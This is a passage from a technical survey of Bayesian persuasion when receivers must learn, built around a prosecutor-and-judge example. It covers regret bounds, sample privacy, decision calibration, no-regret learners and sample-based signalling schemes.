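$$\mathrm{RC}_n(p) \le \Delta\sqrt{\frac{2\ln k}{n}}.$$

In the courtroom example, any report other than G proves innocence, so the judge's only sensible responses are to convict on G or to acquit everyone. Her payoffs have a range of 1, so her regret is at most about $4.7/\sqrt{n}$.

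With enough files, this limit rules out a judge whose belief never changes. If her prior stays at 0.25 and the prosecutor reports 35% of innocent defendants as guilty, she acquits everyone and has a regret of 0.055. That regret exceeds the limit once there are more than about 7,300 files.

### Why the policy shouldn't follow the data too closely

Camara illustrates the difficulty with a regulator who approves drugs and a doctor who prescribes them, both of whom see the same clinical trials. If the regulator approves one drug for reasons unrelated to the trials, the doctor only has to compare it with a placebo. But suppose the regulator approves whichever of 20 drugs did best in the trials. Even if all 20 are useless, the approved drug will look better than the placebo by about 1.9 standard errors on average. The doctor sees only one drug, but is as likely to be misled as if all 20 had been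 approved.

The same thing happens to the judge when the prosecutor can see her estimate and adjusts the investigation to fit it.

*Sample privacy* limits this dependence. A rule for choosing policies is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private if there is a set $E$ of samples, with total probability at least $1-\delta$, such that for every sample in $E$ and every policy $p$,

$$\Pr(p \mid \text{sample}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(p \mid E).$$

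In other words, except for some unlikely samples, seeing the actual data makes the policymaker at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely to choose any given policy. The definition adapts differential privacy, which limits the effect of changing one person's record, by drawing a completely new sample instead. The bound on the agent's regret becomes $4e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{RC}_n(p) + \delta\Delta$, so a policymaker who reacts more strongly to the data must allow for larger mistakes by the agent.

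### The penalised policy

Suppose for now that the policymaker knows the true distribution and only the agent has to learn. The *optimal penalised policy* is the best policy against the worst response that the limit on regret allows:

$$\max_{p}\;\min_{\rho}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_P(p,r,s)\bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{r'}\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_A(p,r',s)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_A(p,r,s)\bigr] \le 4\,\overline{\mathrm{RC}}_n(p).$$

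The agent's response $r$ is drawn from $\rho$, $u_P$ is the policymaker's payoff, and $\overline{\mathrm{RC}}_n(p)$ is an upper bound on the complexity that holds for every distribution of states. The penalty for complexity is implicit, in that a complicated policy raises the limit on regret, which allows worse responses and lowers the payoff the policy guarantees.

In the drug example, the doctor knows what each treatment would cost a patient, and the regulator doesn't. Both want the largest benefit net of cost. The regulator judges each list of approved drugs by the most it could lose relative to the best list, across all possible costs. If the doctor knows how well every drug works, the regulator should approve them all, because any drug left out might be the only cheap one. If the doctor could believe anything, the regulator should approve none. Camara finds this whether the regulator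 maximises the worst-case payoff or minimises the largest regret.

The penalised policy lies between these extremes. It ranks the drugs by their true average effect and approves the $k$-th best if its effect is at least

$$W\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(k+1)}{n}},$$

where $W$ is the width of the range of possible effects. With $W = 1$ and 1,000 observations, the best drug needs an effect of 0.037, the second best 0.047 and the tenth best 0.069. The bar rises because each extra drug gives the doctor another chance to be fooled by a false positive, much as statistical procedures for testing many hypotheses demand stronger evidence. The example leaves out the factor of 4 from the general bound, and with it these thresholds would be about 0.15, 0.19 and 0.28.

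### Finding the policy from the same data

A policymaker who doesn't know the true distribution can approximate the penalised policy in four steps:

1. Treat the frequencies in the data as the true distribution.
2. For each policy, find every response whose regret under those frequencies is within the limit plus a buffer. The buffer is there because a response that is nearly optimal in truth may look poor in the sample.
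3. Score each policy by the lowest payoff that any of these responses would give the policymaker.
4. Add random noise to each score and choose the policy with the highest total.

The noise provides the sample privacy. The limit in step 2 depends on how private the rule is, and the rule's privacy depends on the scores. Camara avoids this circularity by fixing $\varepsilon$ and proving that the finished rule is $(\varepsilon,\delta_n)$-private, where $\delta_n$ shrinks faster than any power of $n$.

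The proof needs the scores to change little when one observation changes. A lemma from Camara and colleagues ensures this, even though the 3/7 scheme collapses suddenly. If the policymaker already allows for a regret of $b > 0$, allowing for a slightly larger $b'$ lowers the worst-case payoff by at most a fraction $(b'-b)/b$ of the payoff range. This is because the agent could mix any response that has regret $b'$ with the best response to get one with regret $b$.

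As $n$ grows, the policymaker's guaranteed payoff approaches the best payoff available when both sides know the true distribution, with the agent breaking ties unfavourably. Suppose that the penalised policy with a known distribution approaches this value at the rate $n^{-\beta}$. Camara proves that the data-driven version can come as close as desired to the rate

$$n^{-\beta/(1+2\beta)}.$$

In the case Camara treats as typical, $\beta = 1/2$ and the rate is about $n^{-1/4}$. The buffer causes much of the slowdown. It has to shrink slowly to protect privacy, so the policymaker plans as if the agent had only on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ observations. The theorem doesn't show that this rate is the best possible, and Camara doesn't examine whether the bounds are tight enough to use with realistic samples.

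### The courtroom with a common dataset

Camara doesn't work through a persuasion example, but the courtroom shows what the guarantee is worth. Let the prosecutor know the true rate of 0.3, and let $b = 4.7/\sqrt{n}$ be the limit on the judge's regret. In the worst case, she refuses to convict on a G with probability $b/(0.3-0.7x)$, so he can guarantee a conviction rate of

$$(0.3+0.7x)\left(1-\frac{b}{0.3-0.7x}\right).$$

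The best choice of $x$ guarantees $(\sqrt{0.6}-\sqrt{b})^2$, provided this is more than 0.3. Otherwise the sender should disclose everything, because a judge who is certain of guilt will convict regardless of the data.

| Case files | Share of innocent reported as guilty | Guaranteed conviction rate | Rate if the judge simply counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
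| 100,000 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Full disclosure is best until there are about 8,400 files, after which the best scheme moves slowly towards the 3/7 optimum. The prosecutor loses many convictions because he doesn't know how the judge learns. If he knew that she simply counted, he could convict 58% of defendants with 10,000 files.

Part of the gap exists because the limit on regret is loose. A judge who counts never has an expected regret above about $0.11/\sqrt{n}$ here, less than a fortieth of what the limit allows. Using this smaller figure as the limit would raise the guarantee at 10,000 files from 0.31 to 0.55.

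The rest of the gap arises because a limit on regret restricts the judge little near a decision boundary. At $x = 0.35$, a judge who acquits on every G loses only 0.055 per case, but the prosecutor loses all his convictions, so even a small limit on her regret lets her acquit on G often. The prosecutor's loss shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$ even though he knows the true rate, whereas with a judge who counts, it shrinks like $\sqrt{(\log n)/n}$.

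This is consistent with the typical rate of $n^{-1/2}$, because Camara assumes a finite list of policies. If the prosecutor had to choose $x$ from a fixed list, the best usable value would lie a fixed distance below 3/7, and his loss relative to that value would eventually shrink like $n^{-1/2}$. The finer the list, the more files he would need before his loss shrank at this rate.

### Why fewer messages can help

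A receiver with $|A|$ actions can respond to a scheme with $|M|$ messages in up to $|A|^{|M|}$ ways. Massart's bound on the complexity therefore grows like $\sqrt{|M|\ln|A|}$, so each additional message can make the receiver less predictable.

Suppose the court hears cases from four equally busy districts, each with a 30% rate of guilt, and the judge doesn't know where a case comes from unless the report names the district. If she knows the prior, naming the district makes no difference. If she has to learn it, a report of "G, north district" requires an estimate for that district alone, based on only about a quarter of her files. She also has 16 sensible responses instead of two, because she can trust or distrust the reports from each district separately.

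The limit on her regret doubles. With 100,000 files, the prosecutor's guarantee falls from 0.43 to 0.36, and he would need four times as many files to restore it. Leaving out the district also helps him when the conviction rate is calculated directly instead of through a cautious bound. Against a judge who simply counts 1,000 files, the best rate is 0.55 if the reports leave out the district and 0.51 if they name it.

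Counting messages can still be misleading. If the prosecutor split G at random into four differently worded reports, Massart's bound would double too, but the Rademacher complexity itself wouldn't change. The judge's task would be no harder, because she knows the scheme and could interpret all four reports from a single estimate of the rate of guilt. Merging messages that call for different actions can also remove information the receiver needs. A regulator who learned only that one of several drugs had done well wouldn't know which to approve.

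### Replacing the prior with trustworthy predictions

Shared data help only if there are enough to learn the prior, which may be impossible when the state has many features. If a file records 30 yes-or-no details about a defendant, there are over a billion possible combinations, and most will never appear in the data. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating the prior. The sender sees the features $X$ and announces a prediction $f(X)$ of an unknown outcome $Y$, and each receiver acts as if the prediction were correct. For example, a government might forecast growing conditions to influence which crops farmers plant.

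The receivers need some reason to believe the predictions. *Calibration* would require every prediction to be right on average, so that 70% of the defendants given a 70% chance of guilt are in fact guilty. *Decision calibration* only requires predictions to be right on average across all the cases in which they lead to the same action. If $a(f(X))$ is the receiver's best action given the prediction, the condition for a single outcome variable is

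$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{a(f(X))=a\}\bigr]=0\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

With several receivers or outcome variables, this condition must hold for each of them. Suppose a predictor gives one group of defendants a 90% chance of guilt and an equally large group 60%, when the true rates are 70% and 80%. These predictions aren't calibrated, but they average 75%, which is also the true rate across the two groups. The judge convicts both groups, as she would if she had heard "75%" each time.

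Tang and colleagues prove that if the left-hand side is always within $\varepsilon$ of zero, a receiver with $m$ actions has swap regret at most $2Lm\varepsilon$, where $L$ measures how sensitive the receiver's payoffs are to the outcome. Trusting the predictions is then nearly as good as following any rule that replaces one action with another.

The sender starts with a finite list $H$ of candidate predictors and may choose among them at random. The aim is to maximise the sender's payoff while keeping the calibration error below a tolerance $\gamma$. The algorithm repeats two steps:

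1. Find the candidate that gives the sender the highest payoff in the data, minus penalties for its calibration errors.
2. Raise the penalties on the errors that this candidate makes.

The output is a random choice among the candidates found in step 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its calibration error is at most $\gamma+\varepsilon$ and the sender's payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under the tolerance $\gamma$, provided the number of observations is of order

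$$\frac{\log(|H|Ndm/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4},$$

where $N$ is the number of receivers and $d$ the number of outcome variables. The fourth power arises because the penalties have to be able to reach about $1/\varepsilon$ to enforce the constraint, and they magnify sampling error by the same factor. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes 16 times as much data. The theorem also assumes that the sender can solve step 1 exactly, which may be hard if the candidates are neural networks.

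The number of possible feature combinations doesn't appear in the formula. Tang and colleagues show that, with one receiver, the sender still does almost as well as a sender who knows the full distribution but can use only schemes that correspond to decision-calibrated mixtures of predictors in $H$. To match an unrestricted informed sender, $H$ might have to include every way of assigning predictions to feature combinations. The logarithm of its size would then be proportional to the number of combinations, which would bring back the data requirement that the method was meant to avoid.

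The receiver's decision also still jumps at the decision boundary. In an example equivalent to one in the paper, half of the defendants are guilty and the features reveal nothing. A predictor that always outputs 51% leads to everyone being convicted, and one that always outputs 49% leads to no convictions, though both have a calibration error of only 0.01. If the list of predictors is finite, the sender can evaluate each one separately. For infinite lists, Tang and colleagues assume that receivers sometimes make mistakes, with probabilities that change smoothly with the prediction, as in Probine and colleagues' approximation.

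### Who has to trust whom?

In the common-dataset model, the judge trusts the prosecutor to run the investigation he announced, and she draws her own conclusions about guilt from the files. A judge who relies on calibrated predictions doesn't need the files or the details of the scheme. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) describes calibration as a weaker form of commitment, because the sender can generate predictions in any way that keeps the calibration error within a set budget.

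The prosecutor's 3/7 scheme fits this framework. He announces a 50% chance of guilt for every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, and 0% for the remaining innocent defendants. These predictions are perfectly calibrated, and he gets his 60% conviction rate without a safety margin. The judge acts on the announced number, so she still convicts if sampling error makes the announced 50% slightly too high.

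Errors that would otherwise hurt the prosecutor now hurt the judge. If the rules tolerate a calibration error of $\gamma$, he can announce a 50% probability of guilt for a share $0.6+2\gamma$ of defendants. With $\gamma = 0.01$, she convicts 62% of them, and her verdicts are right 68% of the time, less often than if she acquitted everyone. In the common-dataset model, by contrast, he has to send better evidence because he is unsure what she will believe.

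A larger tolerance can hurt the receiver, but Feng and Tang give an example in which it raises the receiver's payoff because the sender also changes what the predictions reveal. They take the tolerance as given, though, and warn that receivers may stop trusting the predictions if it is too large.

Someone also has to check the calibration, which requires past predictions and their true outcomes. If the judge did this herself and acted on the observed share of guilty defendants instead of the announced 50%, she would be in the same position as Sood and Best's judge, who refuses to convict about half the time under the 3/7 scheme.

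## What happens when the receiver learns by trial and error over many rounds?

A new judge with no case files could still learn from her own verdicts. Each time she hears a G, she convicts or acquits, later finds out whether the verdict was right, and adjusts. Lin and Chen study such receivers over $T$ rounds, with every state drawn from the same true prior. The sender knows the prior and may change the scheme between rounds.

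### Two kinds of regret

Write $m_t$, $a_t$ and $\omega_t$ for the message, action and state in round $t$, and $u$ for the receiver's payoff. The receiver is a no-regret learner if, for every rule $d$ that assigns one action to each message,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(u(d(m_t),\omega_t)-u(a_t,\omega_t)\bigr)\right]\le \text{Reg}(T),$$

where $\text{Reg}(T)/T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. For a no-swap-regret learner, the same must hold with a limit $\text{SReg}(T)$ for every rule $d(m_t,a_t)$, which may also depend on the action the receiver took.

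The receiver can achieve both kinds of learning by running a separate copy of a standard learning algorithm for each message. With $|A|$ actions and $|M|$ messages, this keeps regret to order $\sqrt{|A||M|T}$ and swap regret to order $|A|\sqrt{|M|T}$, even if the receiver sees only the payoff of the action it took.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that low regret and low swap regret are equivalent when the receiver has only two actions. The gain from swapping the two actions in every round equals the gain from always taking one plus the gain from always taking the other. If neither gain is large, their sum isn't either. A judge who can only convict or acquit therefore has low swap regret whenever she has low regret.

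With three actions, they can come apart. Suppose an investor can sell, buy or wait, with these payoffs:

| Action | Price falls | Price rises |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 0.1 | −1 |
| Buy | −1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

The investor hears the same message on 100 days. The price falls on the first 50 and rises on the last 50. Each day the investor takes the action that would have earned the most so far after this message, starting with selling. Selling earns a total of 5 over the 50 falls and loses it all over the next five rises, so the investor sells for 55 days and then waits for 45. Buying is so far behind after the first 50 days that it catches up only at the end.

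The investor earns 0 in total. Always buying or always waiting would also have earned 0, and always selling would have lost 45, so the investor has no regret. But the price rose on every day the investor waited. Replacing "wait" with "buy" would have earned 45, so the swap regret is 45.

### What the sender can secure

As with a common dataset, the prosecutor needs to know only a limit on the judge's regret, not how she learns. Suppose he uses one scheme throughout and leaves a margin, so that the judge loses $m$ on average each time she acquits after a G. The correct posterior after a G is $(1+m)/2$. If she always obeyed, the conviction rate would be $0.6/(1+m)$, which is about $0.6m$ lower than without the margin.

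Every acquittal after a G adds $m$ to her regret. She can therefore acquit after at most $\text{Reg}(T)/m$ of the Gs, which is a share $\text{Reg}(T)/(Tm)$ of all cases. The prosecutor's loss is at most about

$$0.6\,m+\frac{\text{Reg}(T)}{T\,m}.$$

The best compromise is $m=\sqrt{\text{Reg}(T)/(0.6\,T)}$, with a loss of about $1.55\sqrt{\text{Reg}(T)/T}$.

If the judge's regret is $\sqrt T$, the prosecutor can secure a conviction rate of 0.455 with 10,000 cases and 0.552 with a million. His loss again shrinks only at the rate $T^{-1/4}$.

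Lin and Chen prove the general version. If the sender's payoffs lie between $-B$ and $B$ and every state has probability at least $p_0$, one fixed scheme secures an average payoff of at least

$$U^*-4B\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\left(1+\frac{2}{p_0}\right)}\sqrt{\frac{\text{Reg}(T)}{T}}$$

once $T$ is large enough. Here $U^*$ is the known-prior optimum and $G$ is the payoff margin that Li and Lin call $D$. In the courtroom, the multiplier of $\sqrt{\text{Reg}(T)/T}$ comes to about 11, seven times what the direct calculation gives.

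The square root is unavoidable if the sender knows only a limit on the receiver's regret. For any strategy of the prosecutor, including one that changes from round to round, Lin and Chen construct a judge who causes him a loss of this order. She anticipates his strategy and uses half her permitted regret to make the mistakes that hurt him most. If he departs from the strategy, she switches to an ordinary learning algorithm. Her swap regret stays low throughout, so the stricter condition doesn't protect him.

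Few real judges would learn in such a hostile way. Suppose the judge just counts earlier cases, as Sood and Best's judge does. If the prosecutor uses a fixed scheme with margin $m$, a normal approximation gives about $1/(2m^2)$ wrong acquittals in total, however many cases she hears. With 10,000 cases, his best margin is about 0.055, and he convicts about 55% of defendants instead of the guaranteed 45.5%. His loss against this judge shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$.

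### Why the sender can't gain much more

The prosecutor would benefit for a while if he won the judge's trust with honest reports and then reported everyone as guilty, but her regret limits how much he can gain.

If the judge had acquitted everyone, she would have lost one point for each guilty person she convicted and gained one for each innocent person she convicted. The innocent people she convicts can therefore outnumber the guilty ones by at most her regret, $\text{Reg}(T)$, on average. About $0.3T$ defendants are guilty, so she convicts at most $0.6T+\text{Reg}(T)$ people in expectation, whatever the prosecutor does. With 10,000 cases and regret of 100, the expected conviction rate is at most 0.61.

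This argument works because the judge has only two actions. For games with more actions, Lin and Chen assume low swap regret and prove that the sender's average payoff is at most

$$U^*+\frac{2B}{G}\left(1+\frac{2}{p_0}\right)\frac{\text{SReg}(T)}{T}.$$

The bound holds even if the sender knows the receiver's algorithm and sees how the receiver will respond to each message in a round before choosing that round's scheme.

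In the proof, Lin and Chen turn the whole history into a single scheme. They treat each pair of message and action as one combined message, and average the posteriors over all rounds in which that pair occurred. The averaged posteriors still have the prior as their mean, so they form a valid scheme, and a receiver who takes the action named in each combined message gets the same payoff as the learner did. Low swap regret means this response is within $\text{SReg}(T)/T$ of the best one. Lin and Chen then alter the scheme slightly to make the response exactly optimal. The altered scheme can't beat $U^*$, and the alteration changes the sender's payoff by at most an amount of order $\text{SReg}(T)/T$.

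The upper and lower bounds have different rates because the judge loses more from mistakes in the prosecutor's favour. She loses a full point for each innocent person she convicts beyond what the 3/7 scheme allows, but only $m$ each time she refuses to convict on a G. The same regret therefore allows many more refusals than extra convictions.

Lin and Chen point out that persuasion in this model is the same as *cheap talk*, in which the sender makes no commitment. Over many cases, the prosecutor can still do almost as well as he could with commitment, because the judge's responses depend on how his earlier reports turned out. The judge only has to learn from her own payoffs, whereas Best and Quigley's customers had to agree on when to punish a seller.

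### Small mistakes every time or large mistakes now and then

*Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, gives a more favourable bound for a receiver who knows the prior and the scheme but may take any action within $\gamma$ of the best. If the sender's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the receiver's best and second-best actions in any state, this freedom changes the sender's best achievable payoff by at most $\gamma/(p_0\Delta)$.

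The loss is proportional to $\gamma$ because the limit applies to every decision. If the judge never accepts an expected loss above 0.01, the prosecutor can set the margin just above 0.01. The judge then follows every recommendation, and he convicts 59.4% of defendants. If 0.01 limits only her average loss, he has to allow for a judge who follows most recommendations but rejects others at a larger loss. He can then guarantee a conviction rate of only 45.5%.

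Chen and Lin create the margin by having the scheme, with a small probability, replace its recommendation with the receiver's best action in the realised state. This requires every action to be the unique best choice in some state. The investor's game doesn't meet this condition, because waiting is never best once the investor knows which way the price will move. Lin and Chen's later results require only that each action be uniquely best at some belief, which is true of waiting.

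The earlier paper also covers receivers who nearly best respond to past frequencies. With a fixed scheme, the sender can get as close as desired to the known-prior optimum in the long run, but the paper gives no rate. Against some of these receivers, a sender who changes the scheme over time can do better than that optimum. In Chen and Lin's example, two states are equally likely. The receiver wants to guess the state, and the sender wants the guess to be wrong. Under a known prior, each succeeds half the time.

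The receiver guesses whichever state has been more common after the current message, and tosses a coin to break ties. The sender uses message 1 so that the states behind it alternate between good and bad, starting with good. Good has then been more common before each bad state, so the receiver guesses wrong, and the two are tied before each good state. The sender therefore wins three quarters of these rounds. It sends message 2 in the remaining rounds and wins half of them, which brings its overall success rate to 5/8.

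This doesn't contradict the result for two actions, because the receiver isn't a no-regret learner. After message 1 it guesses right a quarter of the time, but it would have been right half the time by always making the same guess. Learning from frequencies works well against a fixed scheme but can fail badly when the sender reacts to the record.

The prosecutor can use a similar method on the judge who counts, assuming he knows her rule. When the earlier defendants with a G are equally split between guilty and innocent, he reports truthfully. When more of them are guilty, he reports everyone as guilty until the numbers are equal again. After the first G, the record always contains at least as many guilty people as innocent ones, so she convicts every time she sees another G. He gets essentially the full 60% without leaving a margin, compared with about 55% over 10,000 cases under the best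 fixed scheme.

### Exploiting a no-regret learner

The sender can beat the known-prior optimum by a fixed amount per round against some no-regret receivers with three or more actions. Deng and colleagues found this in repeated Stackelberg games. They study *mean-based* learners, who rarely take an action that would have earned much less in total over past rounds than another action. Several popular algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which chooses each action with probability proportional to an exponential function of its total past payoff.

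In their example, the leader plays one action for the first half of the game and another for the second half. The follower's running totals still reflect the first half long after the switch. The leader earns an average of 1 per round, while the best fixed commitment against an informed follower would earn 0.

Lin and Chen adapt this game to persuasion. In the investor's version, suppose that rises and falls are equally likely and that an adviser sends the messages. The adviser gets 2 if the investor waits and the price rises:

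| Investor's action | Adviser's payoff if price falls | Adviser's payoff if price rises |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 0 | 0 |
| Buy | −2 | 0 |
| Wait | −2 | 2 |

An informed investor waits only if a rise is no more likely than a fall, so waiting gives the adviser at most 0 on average. The other two actions never give the adviser more than 0, so the known-prior optimum is 0.

Another example has 200 days, half with rises and half with falls, spread evenly over time. For the first 100 days, the adviser sends message 1 before a fall and message 2 before a rise. For the next 100, the adviser sends message 1 before a rise and a new message 3 before a fall. The investor who follows past totals responds to message 1 as in the earlier example, selling for 55 days and then waiting through 45 rises. The adviser earns 90 in total from those 45 days and nothing from the others, an average of 0.45 per day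 over the 200 days.

Lin and Chen use two messages instead of three, sending message 2 before the falls in the second half. The investor has learned to buy after message 2 and keeps doing so. Their proof counts each of those days as worth 0 to the adviser, but their payoff table gives −2, which would cancel the gain. The third message avoids this loss, so their conclusion holds.

Calculating how much a sender could gain this way is hard in general. Deng and colleagues describe a mean-based learner by the running total for each action. These totals define a point, which the leader tries to steer through regions where the learner takes different actions. Deng and colleagues leave open whether the best path can be computed, and how.

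A receiver can protect itself by keeping swap regret low, and in some games it has no other protection. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues prove in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) that if an algorithm incurs swap regret $R$ on some sequence of payoffs, then in some game a leader playing against it can earn $R/2$ more than the Stackelberg value. The Stackelberg value is the leader's best payoff from committing to one strategy against an informed follower. If $R$ grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so does this extra payoff.

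*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) shows that the leader's best long-run strategy against a no-swap-regret follower is to play the optimal commitment in every round. With finitely many rounds, the leader still needs a margin, and the follower's protection can be slow to take effect. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the leader's payoff approaches the Stackelberg value very slowly. Lin and Chen's upper bound also allows a large gain for many rounds if some action is never better than the alternatives by more than a tiny amount, because the bound has $G$ in the denominator.

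The protection weakens further when the receiver has private information, as a judge with her own sources would. Lin and Chen's upper bound covers private information held by the sender, but not by the receiver. In auctions and other games where the learner has private information, a leader can sometimes exploit even a no-swap-regret learner. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* notes that ruling this out requires a stronger condition.

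Having several learners can hurt the leader instead. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two no-regret learners in which the leader earns less than the Stackelberg value. That value is defined for followers who play a Nash equilibrium, each choosing independently. Learners' actions can become correlated over time, so the leader can guarantee only the value that allows for such correlation. A prosecutor facing several judges whose payoffs depend on one another's verdicts could have the same problem.

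### When states follow no fixed distribution

So far, we have assumed that 30% of defendants are guilty in every period. If the rate can change arbitrarily, there is no true prior for either side to learn, and no scheme chosen in advance is safe. A prosecutor who reports 3/7 of innocent defendants as guilty may find that only 10% of defendants are guilty, in which case he should have reported only 1/9 of the innocent as guilty.

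Camara and colleagues study this problem for a sender who commits to a rule for choosing a scheme in each round. The receiver sees the scheme before responding, and both sides learn the state afterwards. The sender's benchmark is the best single scheme in hindsight, which accounts for how the receiver would have behaved if the sender had used that scheme in every round.

This benchmark is demanding because an early choice can permanently change the receiver's behaviour. Suppose a judge secretly knows who is guilty. If the prosecutor opens with the 3/7 scheme, she follows his reports forever, but if he opens with anything else, she relies on her own knowledge forever. With 30% of defendants guilty, she convicts 60% of them all in the first case and 30% in the second, and he can't tell beforehand which opening to choose. Neither behaviour gives her regret or swap regret of the usual kind, because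 no fixed response to his reports would do better in the first case and her verdicts are always right in the second.

Camara and colleagues rule this out by requiring low *counterfactual internal regret*, which means a receiver with useful information has to use it consistently. Roughly, they group rounds by what the receiver did and by what it would have done if the sender had behaved differently. Within each group, the receiver must not be able to gain much by switching to another response. The judge's verdicts after a different opening would have shown that she could tell the guilty from the innocent, so convicting both on a G would give her high counterfactual regret.

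The receiver might also misbehave on purpose to influence later schemes. For example, a judge could reject good reports, hoping for better ones. The sender's rule removes this incentive by depending on past states but not on past responses.

In each round, the sender makes a calibrated forecast of the state and treats it as if it were a shared prior. The sender then chooses the scheme that does best if the receiver picks the most harmful response within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. For a receiver with no private information, and under some restrictions on the game, the sender's average shortfall against the benchmark is at most

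$$O(\varepsilon)+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(O(\text{CIR})+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{n\,\delta^{1-n}}{T^{1/4}}\right)+O(\sqrt{\delta})\right).$$

Here CIR is the receiver's average counterfactual internal regret, $n$ is the number of states, and $\delta$ is the spacing between the forecasts the sender may use. $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors.

The parameter $\varepsilon$ plays the same role as the prosecutor's margin. If the errors in the bracket add up to $E$, the best $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt E$, and the shortfall is again of order $\sqrt E$.

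The forecasts make the bound extremely weak in practice. With two states and a receiver whose counterfactual regret is negligible, the best choice of $\delta$ gives a bound of order $T^{-1/24}$, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the bound would take about 17 million times as many rounds. The bound is even weaker with more states. It is only an upper limit, so the actual shortfall may be much smaller.

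The bound is worse when the receiver has private information. If the sender can consult that information when forecasting, the forecasting term gains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of schemes. If not, the bound has an extra term that doesn't shrink over time, equal to the gap between what the sender could achieve when the receiver's private information is most helpful to the sender and when it is most harmful. In the courtroom with 30% of defendants guilty, this gap is 0.3, because the prosecutor can get 60% of defendants convicted in the best case but only 30% if the judge already knows the truth.

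*Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) makes this approach more practical by replacing full calibration with a weaker condition, close to the decision calibration that Tang and colleagues use. This exponentially improves how both the computing time and the shortfall depend on the number of states.

Camara and colleagues' approach assumes that the receiver favours the sender when two responses are almost equally good. Collina and colleagues remove this assumption in several special cases, including contracts that pay an agent a fixed share of the proceeds. They choose policies under which the receiver's choice in any near-tie makes little difference to the sender.

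## How much data does the sender need to find a good scheme?

In most of the examples so far, the prosecutor knew that 30% of defendants were guilty. A new prosecutor would have to learn this, either by counting past cases or by watching how judges respond to his reports. He can learn the rate much faster from judges' responses than by counting, but only if the judges already know it.

### Learning from samples of the state

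Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, studied a sender who doesn't know the prior but can draw random states from it. The receiver knows the prior and the sender's method. To choose a recommendation, the sender follows three steps:

1. Draw $K-1$ states and insert the current state among them at a random position.
2. Treat these $K$ states as equally likely and as the only ones possible. Solve the usual linear program for them, but let each recommended action fall short of the receiver's best action by up to $\varepsilon$.
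3. Send the recommendation that the solution gives for the current state.

The receiver never sees the sample. To the receiver, the current state is equally likely to be any of the $K$ states, so a scheme that is persuasive to within $\varepsilon$ for the sample remains so on average over all the samples the sender might have drawn.

This works very well in the courtroom, even with $\varepsilon = 0$. Suppose the prosecutor compares each defendant with one randomly chosen past defendant and recommends conviction if at least one of the two was guilty. He then recommends convicting every guilty defendant and 30% of the innocent ones. The judge's posterior after "convict" is 0.59, and the conviction rate is 51%. With nine past defendants per case, the conviction rate rises to 58.8%. If the judge had to learn the guilt rate herself, she would need more than 10,000 files before the prosecutor could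 reach 58.8%.

The difference arises because the judge here knows the true rate and averages over the prosecutor's sampling errors. This works only if the prosecutor keeps his samples secret. If the judge saw that the one comparison defendant was guilty, she would know that he was going to recommend conviction regardless, and she would acquit. He also needs fresh files for each case, because otherwise she could infer their contents from his earlier reports.

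For games with $n$ actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, Dughmi and Xu prove that the sender comes within $\varepsilon$ of the known-prior optimum if

$$K \ge \frac{256\,n^2}{\varepsilon^4}\log\frac{4n}{\varepsilon}.$$

The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so the method works even when there are too many states to list. The constants are large, though. With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the guarantee requires about 45 million draws for each recommendation.

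A sample may contain too few examples to check recommendations that the optimal scheme rarely makes. The proof replaces each of these recommendations with the receiver's best action in the current state, which is persuasive in any sample. The replacements lower the sender's utility by at most $\varepsilon/2$, and the remaining recommendations are common enough for the sample to be reliable.

### Why exact persuasiveness is harder

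The guarantee holds only if the receiver accepts a small loss from following the recommendations. Dughmi and Xu show that no fixed number of samples is enough in every game if the recommendations must be exactly persuasive.

In their example, a city wants a commuter to walk. On a sunny day, the commuter gets 1 for walking and 0 for driving. On a rainy day, the commuter gets 1 for driving and $1-\delta$ for walking. If it always rains, an exactly persuasive scheme can never recommend walking. If the sun shines on a share $2\delta/(1+2\delta)$ of days, the city can recommend walking every day. With $\delta = 0.01$, that share is about 2%, and a sample of 50 days has a 37% chance of containing no sunny day. The city needs on the order of $1/\delta$ samples to tell the two climates apart, and $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small.

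If the commuter tolerates a loss of 0.01, the city doesn't need to tell the two climates apart. It can recommend walking every day in both, because a commuter who walks in the rain loses only 0.01.

This difficulty doesn't arise in the courtroom example because each verdict is best over a wide range of beliefs, whereas driving is best only if the commuter thinks the chance of sun is below about $\delta$. With exact persuasiveness, the prosecutor's loss is at most about $0.4/\sqrt{K}$ whatever the true rate of guilt.

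The sender can't guarantee an exactly optimal scheme either, even if the receiver tolerates small losses. In another example from Dughmi and Xu, the sender's best scheme depends on whether a very rare state ever occurs, and no fixed number of samples is enough to determine this.

### Staying persuasive while learning

Zu and colleagues also want exact persuasiveness, but they allow a small probability of failure and exclude games like the commuter's, by requiring a minimum probability for each state and a minimum size for the region where each action is best. Their sender can't draw extra states and has only the ones that have occurred in earlier rounds. In round $t$, the sender does the following:

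1. Estimate the prior by the share of past rounds in which each state occurred.
2. Take all priors within $\ell_1$ distance $\varepsilon_t$ of this estimate as candidates.
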